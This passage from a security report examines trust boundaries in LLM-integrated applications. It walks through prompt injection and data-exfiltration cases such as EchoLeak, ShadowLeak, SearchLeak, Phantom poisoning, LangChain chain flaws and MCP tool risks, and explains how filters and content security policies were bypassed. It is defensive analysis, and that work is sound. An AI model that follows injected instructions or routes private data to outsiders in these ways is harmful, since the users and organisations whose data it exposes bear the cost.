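A second check at the original store solves much of this problem. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes a service that filters results with the copied lists first, then checks with SharePoint, Google Drive or another supported store that the user may still open each one. If the check fails or takes too long, the service withholds the document. The live check can only remove results, so someone who has just gained access still has to wait for the next synchronisation. The service does not run the live check on files in Amazon S3, because their access lists come from a file the customer supplies.

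AWS says this filtering is "not a security boundary", because the service doesn't verify who is asking. The application passes it an email address, and the service looks up that address's permissions. If the application takes the address from the prompt, a prompt injection can change it. If the company reassigns a former employee's address to a new hire, the new hire may inherit the old permissions. The filter only controls which documents an address can retrieve, so the application's login has to verify the user's identity.

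Administrators also need a way to inspect the permissions that the index copied. In September 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) announced a function for auditing them.

### Permissions that were wrong all along

Even an exact copy of an access list includes the original's mistakes. Harang's (2024) talk *Practical LLM Security*, based on problems that NVIDIA's security team had seen in deployed systems, describes companies that wanted an assistant to search all their documents. Harang argues that employees are bad at setting and maintaining permissions, and that retrieval is very effective at finding things. A salary file that anyone in the company could open might have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look, but the assistant finds it as soon as someone asks a related question.

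John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft's Copilot assistant shows employees only material they already have permission to view, but many can still view far more than anyone intended. Common reasons are public links, sites open to the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents and so has a commercial interest in the problem, told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to the wrong employees. Microsoft also calls such oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

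The assistant followed the access list, so it is arguably not at fault, but the company was also relying on obscurity, which the assistant removed. The enforcement point is the document store's own access list, which someone has to correct. Until then, the indexing program can leave out the affected sites. Harang also suggests using the assistant's search to find badly protected documents before employees do.

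Software sometimes fails to apply a correctly configured rule. In early 2026, companies found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though they had configured it to ignore them. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error exempted two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, from the rule. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The emails were in the user's own mailbox, so the bug did not by itself show them to colleagues. A test with one labelled email in each folder would have found the error.

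### Documents written to influence someone else's answer

Read permissions protect document owners, but they do little for the person asking a question, whose answer may depend on a document that someone else wrote to mislead them. Adding text to a document store for this purpose is called *poisoning*.

In one of Harang's cases, an attacker shared a malicious Google document with a victim without the victim noticing. Sharing the document gave the victim permission to read it, so a filter that checked the victim's permissions would let it through. A filter that checked authorship could have stopped it. Harang recommends limiting searches to documents that the user or the user's organisation owns. His main lesson is to restrict retrieval to vetted, authoritative sources wherever possible.

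An attacker can also choose which questions the document will affect. Harang describes Phantom, an attack that Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker finds words that make a document match a chosen topic, adds instructions for the model, and gets the document into the store. The instructions might make the model refuse to answer, criticise the topic or repeat everything else in the context. In the last case, an attacker who can only write to the store gets the model to disclose other people's text, but still needs a way to see the answer.

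If the company adds resolved support emails to its index so that the support assistant can learn from past cases, every customer can write to that index, even though customers cannot edit the company's internal documents. The enforcement point is the indexing program, which can reject text from outside the company or put it in a separate index that the assistant does not search when answering general questions.

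Companies also need to be able to remove poisoned text once they find it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) compared three ways to do this, and all three removed all the poisoned text in its test. Removing everything from the same source caused about 83% collateral removal, meaning the loss of harmless material. Removing only the same batch reduced this to about 43%, and tracing the exact items reduced it to zero. These figures don't measure how often poisoning works, but they are a strong reason to record where each chunk came from.

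In the same experiments, filtering after the search had an advantage. It took effect as soon as the researchers marked the poison as removed, whereas a filter inside the index of one database, Milvus Lite, still let the poison through in about 29 to 48% of probes immediately after the change. An early filter is the better main defence, and a late one is useful for changes that the index does not yet reflect.

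### Notes that outlast their source

Saved notes can lose a document's permissions and preserve an attacker's instructions. Suppose a member of the safety team discusses the recall with the assistant, which saves a note that the kettle has a fault. The next day, someone in sales asks about kettles and the application loads the note. The retrieval filter blocks the memo but not the note, because the note is new text with no access list.

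Arceo and Narsing describe a similar problem in long conversations, where an application keeps earlier material without checking permissions again. They propose storing each tenant's data separately and rechecking permissions at every turn. For the support assistant, the enforcement point is the code that saves and loads notes. That code could keep each person's notes separate. Alternatively, it could attach to each note the access lists of all the documents in the context when the model wrote it, and show the note only to people on every list. The second option lets colleagues share more knowledge but requires the application to track each note's sources.

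Suppose a customer's email causes the model to save a note that this customer's refunds need no approval. Later sessions load the note as the assistant's own record, with no sign that it came from a customer's email. A single successful injection can therefore affect many conversations, even after the email is deleted. Harang lists memory kept between sessions as one place where attackers can make data persist, though he doesn't present a case of it. The code that saves notes could require a staff member's approval for anything derived from an email, or accept only fixed fields such as a preferred language. Approval is the weaker check, because a busy employee may accept a plausible note.

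### Logs and the model provider

In Harang's example of a logging leak, someone keeps summaries of job interviews on a company laptop and builds an assistant that searches them and uses a cloud-hosted model. The assistant works as intended, but each prompt includes long excerpts from the summaries, and the model service logs both prompts and responses. Anyone who can read the log can now read about the candidates.

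The retrieval filter can't prevent this, because the owner of the notes was allowed to search them. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* makes the same point about company logs, where engineers may see summaries of documents they could not open. It would help to enforce permissions in the logging code, which can omit the text, and in the log store's access list. Harang prefers to log no prompts or responses or, as a second choice, to log them only when the user opts in.

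Investigators, however, need records to reconstruct an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to keep every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter. But this also preserves every confidential passage. One compromise is to log an identifier for each retrieved document instead of its text, so that investigators must open the original under its own access rule. This works only if the document store keeps old versions, because the document may have changed since the model read it.

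An outside provider can read the data an application sends it, even if the company keeps no log of its own. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, including production passwords, and sent the contents to an external AI service. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose product detected the leak. A tool that returned only the requested token would have prevented the leak.

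A contract can forbid a provider from keeping prompts, but it is not an enforcement point because it does not stop a prompt from being sent. The company's last chance to block a prompt is in its own code, before the call to the model. Once a prompt is sent, its confidentiality also depends on the provider's security. In October 2026, Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* reported a leak at the AI service 302.ai that included private chats and business documents. Toyo Keizai's *｢これ､自分が見ていい資料じゃないですよね…？｣* describes a cloud misconfiguration at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that left about a million lines of logs open to outsiders.

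### Shared caches

A cache stores earlier results so the application can return them faster. Suppose the support assistant caches answers by question alone, and a safety team member asks whether the kettle has any known faults and gets an answer based on the memo. If someone in sales then asks the same question, the application returns the stored answer without searching, so the retrieval filter never runs. The cache lookup therefore has to be an enforcement point too. It can match on the user's permissions as well as the question, and discard the answer when those permissions change.

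A cache can reveal information through its response times, even if it returns only harmless results. NVIDIA gives the example of a search tool that responds faster to queries it has already seen, which lets one user infer what others have asked about. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this but removes much of the benefit of caching.

### Refusals that confirm a secret

Harang's talk describes a company that blocked its assistant from mentioning a secret project. A user asks about "project c", then "project cass", and each time the assistant replies that it found no references. When the user asks about "project cassiterite", the assistant says it can't discuss the subject. The different reply confirms that the project exists and that the user has guessed its name.

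Office 365 IT Pros got a similar response from Copilot Chat while testing the confidentiality filter with an email about a fictional "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the sensitivity label. Nothing leaked in that test because the person asking had written the email. The same reply to somebody without access would have revealed that a confidential message about the project existed.

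Filtering the assistant's output cannot easily prevent this leak, because a visible refusal can reveal that there is something to hide. Checking permissions before the search would have stopped it. If the retrieval code never finds the forbidden document, the assistant can give the same "no references found" reply for a secret project as for one that doesn't exist.

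## Model output that becomes an action or a message

Checking permissions before a search keeps forbidden documents out of the context, but it doesn't control what the support assistant does with the remaining text. The model's output can become a database query, an email or a page on a staff member's screen, and anyone who wrote part of the context may have influenced it. Before acting on the output, the application needs to check that it has the expected form and that the person who made the request is entitled to the result. Several well-documented flaws arose because the application checked only the form, or neither.

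### Text that another component executes

In Harang's two-step summary of the pattern, the application asks the model to translate a request into something such as code or a query, and another component then uses the translation to get data. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) follows this pattern through eight familiar kinds of web vulnerability, with documented cases for five and constructed scenarios for the rest. It concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Sometimes the attacker had no way to reach that component directly.

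| Model's output | Component that acts on it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | Database | Someone reads or changes other people's records |
| Program code | Interpreter | The server runs a program of the attacker's choice |
| Operating-system command | Command line | A second command runs alongside the intended one |
| Web address | Program that fetches pages | The program contacts a service closed to outsiders |
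| HTML | User's browser | A script runs with the user's login |

Early examples came from LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes flaws in three of its ready-made components, called chains, that became public in 2023:

- A maths chain had the model turn a question into Python code and then ran the code. A user could ask the model to repeat some other code instead. This flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.
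- A chain for calling web services fetched an address that the model supplied, and a user could get the model to supply a different one. Security engineers call this *server-side request forgery*, because the attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf.
- A database chain had the model write an SQL query and then ran it.

Each chain put the user's question into a prompt template. In the maths chain, the developers assumed the template would keep the model's output to mathematics, but nothing in the code enforced this, so whoever wrote the question could decide what the interpreter ran. The chains seem to have been mainly examples of what LangChain could do, and its developers removed them from the core library.

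The database chain also lacked the protection of a parameterised query, because the model wrote the whole command. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023) studied applications of this type. As Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount, the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any statement, so an outsider could get the full list of users by asking in plain English. An attacker could also store a record that later made the chatbot tell other users there were no job postings. Instructions in the prompt not to delete or change data did not reliably prevent either.

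For a narrow task, the developer can write the query and let the model supply only a value, such as an order number. The same approach works for web addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application, TicketOracle, whose chatbot uses a tool that can fetch any address to answer questions about concerts. The application's administrative interface accepts requests only from its own machine, but the tool runs on that machine, so an outsider who can influence the chatbot may reach the interface. The seven models they tested differed substantially in how susceptible they were. If the tool accepted only an event number and ordinary code built the address, an attacker could not choose the address, whichever model the developer used.

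Some products have to run generated code because that is their purpose. Harang describes one that answered questions about a loaded dataset. A model first checked that the question was on topic, then the generated code ran in a restricted version of Python. A layered injection passed the topic check, and its code escaped the restrictions by importing a forbidden module indirectly. Harang's long-term remedy is to run such code in an isolated, temporary environment: "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." The environment is then the enforcement point and limits what the code can reach, however the attacker wrote it.

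### What each check establishes

Suppose a customer emails the company about a kettle, order 4417. An injected instruction in the email leads the model to request order 5820, which belongs to someone else. The application could check the request in five ways:

1. *Syntax.* Can the software parse the model's output as a tool call? It can.
2. *Schema.* Does the tool exist, and do the arguments have the right types? They do.
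3. *Value.* Does the argument look like an order number, and does the order exist? It does.
4. *Authorisation.* May the person behind the request see this order? The answer depends on whose permissions the code checks.
5. *Purpose.* Does answering this email require this order? It does not.

A call can pass the first three checks and still be unauthorised, because they examine only the call, which doesn't show who is entitled to make it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly reported case in which a chatbot looked up orders by a number consisting of a fixed prefix and six digits. The developer had designed the tool to accept these calls, but the chatbot didn't check whether the person asking had logged in or owned the order. Anyone who guessed a valid number could get another customer's email address and shipping details, and because attempts weren't limited, an attacker could work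 through the numbers.

### Whose authority a tool call uses

The credential sent to the order database determines what it returns. The company could use a shared service account, the staff member's own credentials or a credential limited to one task.

With a *shared service account*, the assistant logs in to the database as itself. Because it handles all customers, its account can read all orders, so the database returns order 5820. The database's log shows only that the request came from the assistant. The developer can add a permission check to the application, but NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* warns that checks added after the model requests a function tend to fail open, meaning that if a developer forgets one, the function works for everybody.

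With *delegated credentials*, application code attaches the staff member's session token, a temporary proof of login, to the request, so the model never handles the token. NCC Group, a security consultancy, recommends this because it fails closed, meaning that a request without a valid session gets nothing. A warehouse worker who can't see payment details can't get them through the assistant. But a support employee may be allowed to see every order, so the database returns order 5820 and the model may include the details in its reply to the customer. Delegation stops staff from exceeding their own permissions, but it lets anyone whose text influences the model use those permissions. It works much better when the person using the assistant is the only one who can influence it. If the order-number chatbot had required customers to log in and used their sessions, they could have seen only their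 own orders.

With a *task-limited credential*, code identifies the customer when the staff member opens the email, then issues a credential that can read only that customer's orders and expires after, say, ten minutes. The database rejects any request for order 5820, regardless of the model's output. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, recommends this kind of grant, limited in scope and lifetime, with a new authorisation if the agent needs more. It contrasts such grants with *ambient authority*, the full set of permissions an agent inherits from the account it runs under.

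| Credential | Order 4417 | Order 5820 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Returned | Returned | Every check depends on application code |
| Staff member's credentials | Returned | Returned if the employee may see all orders | The email's author can exploit the employee's permissions |
| Task-limited credential | Returned | Refused | Code may identify the wrong customer |

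As with the database views, the last option depends on application code, not the model, identifying the customer. The model therefore sees a simpler function than the one the application runs:

```
Model requests:     get_order(order_number)
Application runs:   get_order(order_number, customer_id, credential)
```

Identifying the customer also needs care, because an email's sender address can be forged. The application could accept only authenticated senders, or send replies only to the address already on the customer's account. Limiting lookups to the customer's own orders can also inconvenience ordinary users. If someone asks about a gift their spouse ordered, the lookup fails, and an employee has to find the order or approve wider access.

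NVIDIA's general rule is that each service call should use the lowest privilege level of anyone who contributed to the prompt. In the order lookup, that is the customer's level, which the task-limited credential provides. But permissions can't always be ranked from lowest to highest. If the context also includes a passage by an employee in another department who can't see any orders, the rule, taken literally, would block the assistant from looking up even order 4417. The rule is easiest to apply when few people have contributed to the context, so the developer could run the lookup before retrieving any internal documents.

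### Tools from outside companies

Suppose the company adds parcel tracking to the assistant through an MCP server run by a courier. Data now crosses the boundary with the courier at three points.

The tool's description enters the context before the assistant tracks any parcels, and it can influence requests unrelated to parcels. The courier could use the description to tell the model to supply the customer's order history along with the tracking number. The arguments of each call go to the courier, so any unnecessary detail in them is a leak. The results return as text that the courier doesn't entirely control, such as a delivery note typed by a driver, and that text can contain an injection.

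Ordinary code can enforce rules at the first two points. It can load only a description that someone at the company has approved, and it can reject any argument other than a tracking number. It can limit the results to fields such as a date and a delivery status, but any free text that the assistant needs remains untrusted. An approved description also may not match what the tool's code does.

Chen and colleagues say MCP turns tool integration into a supply-chain problem, because independent developers write and distribute the tools. Public registries list tens of thousands of servers, and a server's description can change after a company starts using it. Users can check a server again when it is updated, but Schneider says in *Why MCP security is different* that few people do. Little research covers this boundary. Of the 50 papers in Chen and colleagues' review, 17 concern untrusted content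 reaching an agent and only two concern registries and the supply chain. Both of those come from neighbouring fields.

The company that runs an MCP server can't assume its callers are trustworthy either. The security company Snyk found a flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-5277, in a server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud services. Such servers often run on a developer's own computer, where outsiders can't connect to them, but an attacker's text can still reach them through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that an attacker could put instructions in a code repository that the developer's coding assistant reads. When the developer later makes a routine request, the model could add a second command to the tool call, and the server would run both.

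It is also often unclear whose authority the server uses. Schneider argues that the protocol doesn't inherently identify the user behind a request, so a server with broad permissions may give everyone the same access. The protocol has a separate authorisation specification, and security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025) addresses confused deputies among proxy servers, which forward requests to another service. A developer can therefore identify users to a server but shouldn't assume that a particular server checks them. If the company uses one courier account for all its parcels, the courier can't tell which customer is asking, so the company's own code has to check that the tracking number belongs to that customer's order.

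### Messages between agents

The company might later split the assistant into two agents, one that reads and summarises customer emails and another that issues refunds. An instruction in a customer's email can survive in the summary and reach the refund agent. A developer might still treat the summaries as internal and trustworthy, because the refund agent receives messages only from the email agent. According to NCC Group, a model that receives another model's output should have the same level of trust as the first model, which is no more trustworthy than its least trusted source. A login between the agents shows which program sent a message, but not whose text influenced it.

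NCC Group concludes that output from a model exposed to untrusted material must never reach a model trusted with sensitive operations. That rule is sensible for free text but stricter than necessary for a message with fixed fields. If the email agent can send only an order number and one of four reasons for a refund, a hostile customer may get it to choose the wrong reason but can't use it to pass on an instruction.

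The refund agent must still check whose authority it is using. If it treats a request from the email agent as approval and relies on its own permission, which covers any order, it becomes a confused deputy. The email agent could instead pass along a credential for that customer's order, which the refund service would check along with the amount and the refund rules. Chen and colleagues list abuse of delegation between agents, collusion and information leaks among nine recurring types of failure.

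### Displayed answers that send data out

If the support assistant's interface loads external images, the staff member's screen is a fifth sink, because showing a draft there can send data outside the company. Many chat interfaces interpret the model's output as *markdown*, a plain-text notation that software converts into headings, links and images. To display an image, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. The address can also contain other text, such as a customer's order details, and whoever runs the server can read that text in its log. The staff member may see only a broken image.

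A link can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click it. Harang credits Johann Rehberger with publicising the image version in 2023 and describes another that hid the destination behind an inviting link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that researchers found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. An email led Copilot to retrieve information from the user's inbox and put it invisibly into a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. When Amazon Q for Business had a leak of this kind, Amazon stopped displaying links. Harang suggests less drastic measures, such as loading content only from approved sites and always showing a link's real destination.

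Some interfaces also let the browser run model output as a program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration in which DeepSeek's chat page ran a script in the model's answer, giving it access to the user's login token. The code that displays an answer can prevent this by converting anything that resembles HTML into plain text.

Controls in the browser don't help when the provider's own computers send the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained the data. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own devices might not have recorded anything. Researchers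 reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. The provider has to enforce the control, and can do so by restricting the addresses the agent visits after reading private data.

### EchoLeak, boundary by boundary

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) combined most of these failures in one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim Security discovered it, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the details. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's email, files and chats for relevant material. An outsider could send the employee one email, and if the employee later asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it, Copilot's answer could send internal data to the outsider's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

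| Boundary crossed | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to Copilot | Only employees can use Copilot, so outsiders can't influence it | Copilot reads email from anyone |
| Email to context, through an injection detector | An injection looks like an instruction to an AI system | The instructions addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Email to context, through search | Search retrieves an email only for questions it helps to answer | One long email had sections on many common workplace subjects |
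| Email to internal data within the context | The model uses an outsider's email only as information | The model followed the email and selected sensitive data from other material |
| Answer to screen, through a link filter | The filter recognises every outside link and image | Markdown has other ways of writing them, which the filter missed |
| Browser to the internet | Sites on Microsoft's approved list won't pass data to outsiders | A Microsoft Teams service fetched any address it received |
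| Answer to employee | Copilot's references reveal where an answer came from | The email told its recipient not to refer to it |

The approved list in the sixth row is a *content security policy*, which tells the browser where a page may load images from. It blocked a direct request to the attacker's server. The researchers first got around it through SharePoint, but that route would have required the employee to accept an invitation. The Teams service did not need this step.

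Ordinary access control worked throughout. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, including both the email and the internal files, so neither delegated credentials nor a permission check on each document could have prevented the leak. Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a traditional attack that is essentially Hardy's confused deputy. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. The system lacked a rule to stop an outsider's text from determining which internal data leaves the company.

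In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose separating external content from internal documents in the prompt, for example with tags marking it as text the model should not follow. Nasr and colleagues' tests of marking defences suggest that tags alone would not stop a determined attacker. Reddy and Gujral also recommend stricter content security policies and access control based on where content came from, both of which ordinary code can enforce. Excluding outsiders' emails whenever the context includes internal files would have broken the chain at the fourth row, but it would also have prevented Copilot from comparing a supplier's email with the company's own records.

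Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, according to Reddy and Gujral, and the flaw's public record followed on 11 June. The record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation and gives two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft's treats the attack as crossing a security boundary, with harm extending beyond the vulnerable component into something with a separate security authority, while the other score does not.

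They also disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia presents it as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, while Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral say that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, which is hard to reconcile with the Copilot flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2024. Ravia's narrower claim is more convincing, that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what data could leak, and EchoLeak did neither.

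Two of the same assumptions failed again a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an employee clicked a link that opened Copilot's search page and contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot's filter made outside images harmless only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft's list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Varonis recommends filtering output as it is displayed and checking lists of approved sites for any that will fetch an address supplied by someone else.

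## Why the boundaries go undocumented

A team can't check an assumption such as "only employees can influence Copilot" unless somebody has stated it, and in some deployed applications nobody has. Two large studies of MCP servers also found that tool descriptions often omit or misstate what the tools do. The causes are harder to establish. The best evidence comes from software in general, where teams often discuss threats but seldom keep a current written record. Language models add further reasons, but the evidence for these is thinner.

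### An observation without a count

In his 2024 talk, Harang lists "incorrect or undocumented trust boundaries" among the problems that NVIDIA's security specialists had seen in deployed systems. By then he had helped test and secure dozens of applications built on language models, so this is good evidence that the problem occurs in real products.

The phrase doesn't show how common the problem is. Harang gives no counts, the applications NVIDIA examined were not a random sample, and he says those using retrieval are over-represented. The phrase also combines two failures. An incorrect boundary is in the wrong place or has the wrong rule, while an undocumented one has no written record, though the code may still enforce a sensible rule there.

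A missing record can cause harm later even if the code is sound when it is written. Suppose the programmer who wrote the support assistant's notes feature knows that all staff share the saved notes but never writes this down. Sharing is harmless at that point because the assistant searches only documents that every employee may read. After the programmer leaves, a colleague adds the product safety team's documents, with a correct permission filter on the search. The recall memo can now reach the sales department through a saved note. Each programmer's code worked as intended, but the second programmer had no way to know that all staff shared the notes.

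### What tool descriptions leave out

Tool descriptions let outsiders compare what many developers wrote with what their code does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They call a tool inconsistent if it meets either of these conditions:

```
claimed functionality ≠ actual functionality
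actual effects ⊄ declared effects
```

The second condition covers code that has at least one effect the description doesn't mention, but not descriptions that declare an effect that never happens. Shi and colleagues divide the two conditions into seven types and illustrate them with a file-finding tool.

| Type | What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
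| Overclaimed functionality | Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Searches local files | Deletes a local file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Processes" local files | Searches them by name |
| Side effect: resource use | Searches local files | First indexes the whole disk |
| Side effect: changed state | Searches local files | First gives everyone full access to the folder |
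| Side effect: data leakage | Searches local files | Also sends the search text to an outside server |

The data leakage type is an undocumented trust boundary in the strict sense, because data reaches a principal that isn't in the tool's description. In one real case, a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" uploaded the file to an external service. If the support assistant used that tool on customers' complaints, a diagram based on the description would show the whole conversion happening inside the company. Overclaiming can also hide a boundary problem. Another tool was described as requiring the user's approval for every order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted orders without approval. A diagram based on that description would include an enforcement point that doesn't exist.

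To check so many tools, Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker. For each tool, it works as follows:

1. It collects the description, the tool's main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any calls to sensitive functions such as those that contact the network.
2. It asks a Claude model whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately asks whether they are inconsistent.
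3. If the two answers give different labels, a further prompt compares the reasons and picks a final label.

The researchers ask both questions because the wording biases the model. On a sample of 400 real tools that people had also checked, the first question alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the 19,200. However, 2,170 tools had no description, so the rate among the 17,030 it could compare was 11.20%. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the flagged cases, about 470 tools, and overclaimed functionality was the most common type at 35.4%. About 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

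In the hand-checked sample, 8 of the 200 flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the 200 unflagged tools were inconsistent. Shi and colleagues calculate that the program finds 97% of inconsistencies, but that figure applies only to a sample in which half the tools were flagged. The program left about 15,100 tools unflagged in the full set. At the same error rate of 5 in 200, it would have missed roughly 380 inconsistent tools and found about 83% of the total, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be nearer 13% than 11%. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five errors.

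Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of defects in 10,831 servers, which they collected in March 2025. They distinguish 18 kinds, many of which concern usability more than security, such as tools with the same name. Four kinds bear on boundaries:

| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Unclear limits on what the tool does | 1,137 |
| Behaviour that the description doesn't declare | 931 |
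| Missing side effects | 773 |
| Described behaviour that doesn't exist | 572 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did the labelling, so these counts deserve less weight than Shi and colleagues' hand-checked results. Wang and colleagues infer that developers write code first and treat descriptions as an afterthought. That is plausible, but they studied finished servers and didn't ask developers how they worked.

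Their experiments suggest another possible reason. In ten groups of five servers with equivalent functions, they rewrote one server's description to meet their standard, and a model then chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When they varied one quality at a time, clearly stating the tool's function raised its selection rate by 11.6 percentage points, while providing complete information, which includes side effects, raised it by 5.9. A developer who wants models to choose a tool therefore has more to gain from explaining what it can do than from disclosing its side effects. This may help explain why overclaiming is so common, though neither study tests that.

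Both studies measure tool descriptions, not boundary documents. An accurate description can still omit whose permissions the tool uses or who may read its results, and a company with careless descriptions may still have an excellent internal threat model. Most public MCP servers come from independent developers or research groups, so the rates may not apply to tools a company writes for itself.

The share of LLM-integrated applications with a written threat model would directly measure how often boundaries are documented. The closest available figure is probably from a survey by Check Point, a security vendor. According to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*, 56% of organisations had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc. But a company can test an application without documenting its boundaries, and vice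 versa.

### Threat models in ordinary software

Developers of LLM-integrated applications may not document boundaries because hardly any developers do. Interviews with practitioners in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) partly support this explanation. Seventeen interviewees agreed that threat modelling is widely used in practice and 8 disagreed, but most of those who did threat modelling used a light, informal version. Five people in regulated fields such as cars and medical devices mentioned formal methods.

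Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven organisations with thousands of employees each. All of them valued threat modelling and agreed that teams should repeat it as a system changes, but teams mostly did it once and seldom updated the result. Some sessions began with attempts to correct the architecture diagrams, because these were almost never current. One specialist said no single accurate record existed, even at a conceptual level.

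Many of these specialists valued the discussion more than the document, because the discussion taught developers to think about attacks, while a written report took a lot of time for an uncertain benefit. A team with this attitude may understand its boundaries well on the day of the session, but a programmer who joins two years later gets little help from that discussion.

Open-source developers leave even less documentation. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, and almost all considered threats only as they came to mind. Most drew diagrams of their systems, but others relied entirely on memory. One said, "I'm pretty good at holding complex systems in my head." About half recorded threats mainly in public issue trackers, where each threat has its own entry and it is hard to see them all together.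 They worked this way because many were volunteers with little time or security training, and no one person oversaw the whole project.

Threat modelling is probably less common than the two sets of interviews suggest. Verreydt and colleagues sought people directly involved in it, and Kaur and colleagues excluded developers who never considered threats. Even so, more than half of the open-source developers had worked on at least one project without any threat modelling.

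"Uncommon" is therefore an inaccurate description of threat modelling, at least at large organisations. Threat Modeling Connect's *How many threat models does your team create in a year?* cites a community survey in which most companies produced between 10 and 100 threat models a year, regardless of size. At that rate, a small company might cover all its applications, but a company with thousands would cover only a few per cent a year.

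The Dutch interviews took place between August 2022 and February 2023, before most companies had any applications built on language models, so missing and outdated boundary records are an older problem. This explanation has the best evidence, but it leaves open whether language models make the problem worse.

### Routes that the model chooses at run time

Trust and security boundaries might go undocumented partly because an agent's data flows don't exist yet when the developer designs it. Harang calls this dynamic orchestration, in contrast to the fixed sequence of a basic retrieval application, which searches once and then answers.

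A developer can't list every sequence of actions an agent will take, but a boundary record doesn't require that list. The developer knows the support assistant's sources and sinks before it handles any email, because a programmer had to connect each one. So the developer can write a rule for each of the 24 routes between them, whether or not the model ever uses it.

NVIDIA's cases also count somewhat against this explanation. Retrieval applications, which follow a fixed sequence, were over-represented among them, yet the list of problems still included undocumented boundaries. Harang doesn't say which applications had this problem, so it may have occurred mostly in the agents.

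The explanation is stronger if the tools can change after the design is finished. If the courier adds a tool to its MCP server or rewrites a description, the company's record can go out of date even though its own programmers changed nothing. Loading only approved tools avoids this, but someone then has to review each update.

Existing threat-modelling methods may also fit these applications badly. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) argues that current tools are immature, require security expertise and aren't adapted to threats specific to language models. It also argues that components whose behaviour varies from run to run need a new or adapted method. The paper is a research plan and offers little evidence that poor tools stop developers from recording boundaries. Its proposed method still starts with an ordinary data flow diagram, which suggests that the usual notation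 can at least represent the parts of such a system.

### Rules that exist only in prompts

A reviewer of an ordinary application can look for access rules in the code and in database and file-store settings, but in an LLM-integrated application some of the rules may be sentences in the system prompt. In Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, James Wickett, chief executive of DryRun Security, says that some teams try to correct a model's behaviour only through prompts or further training, without enforcing policy in code.

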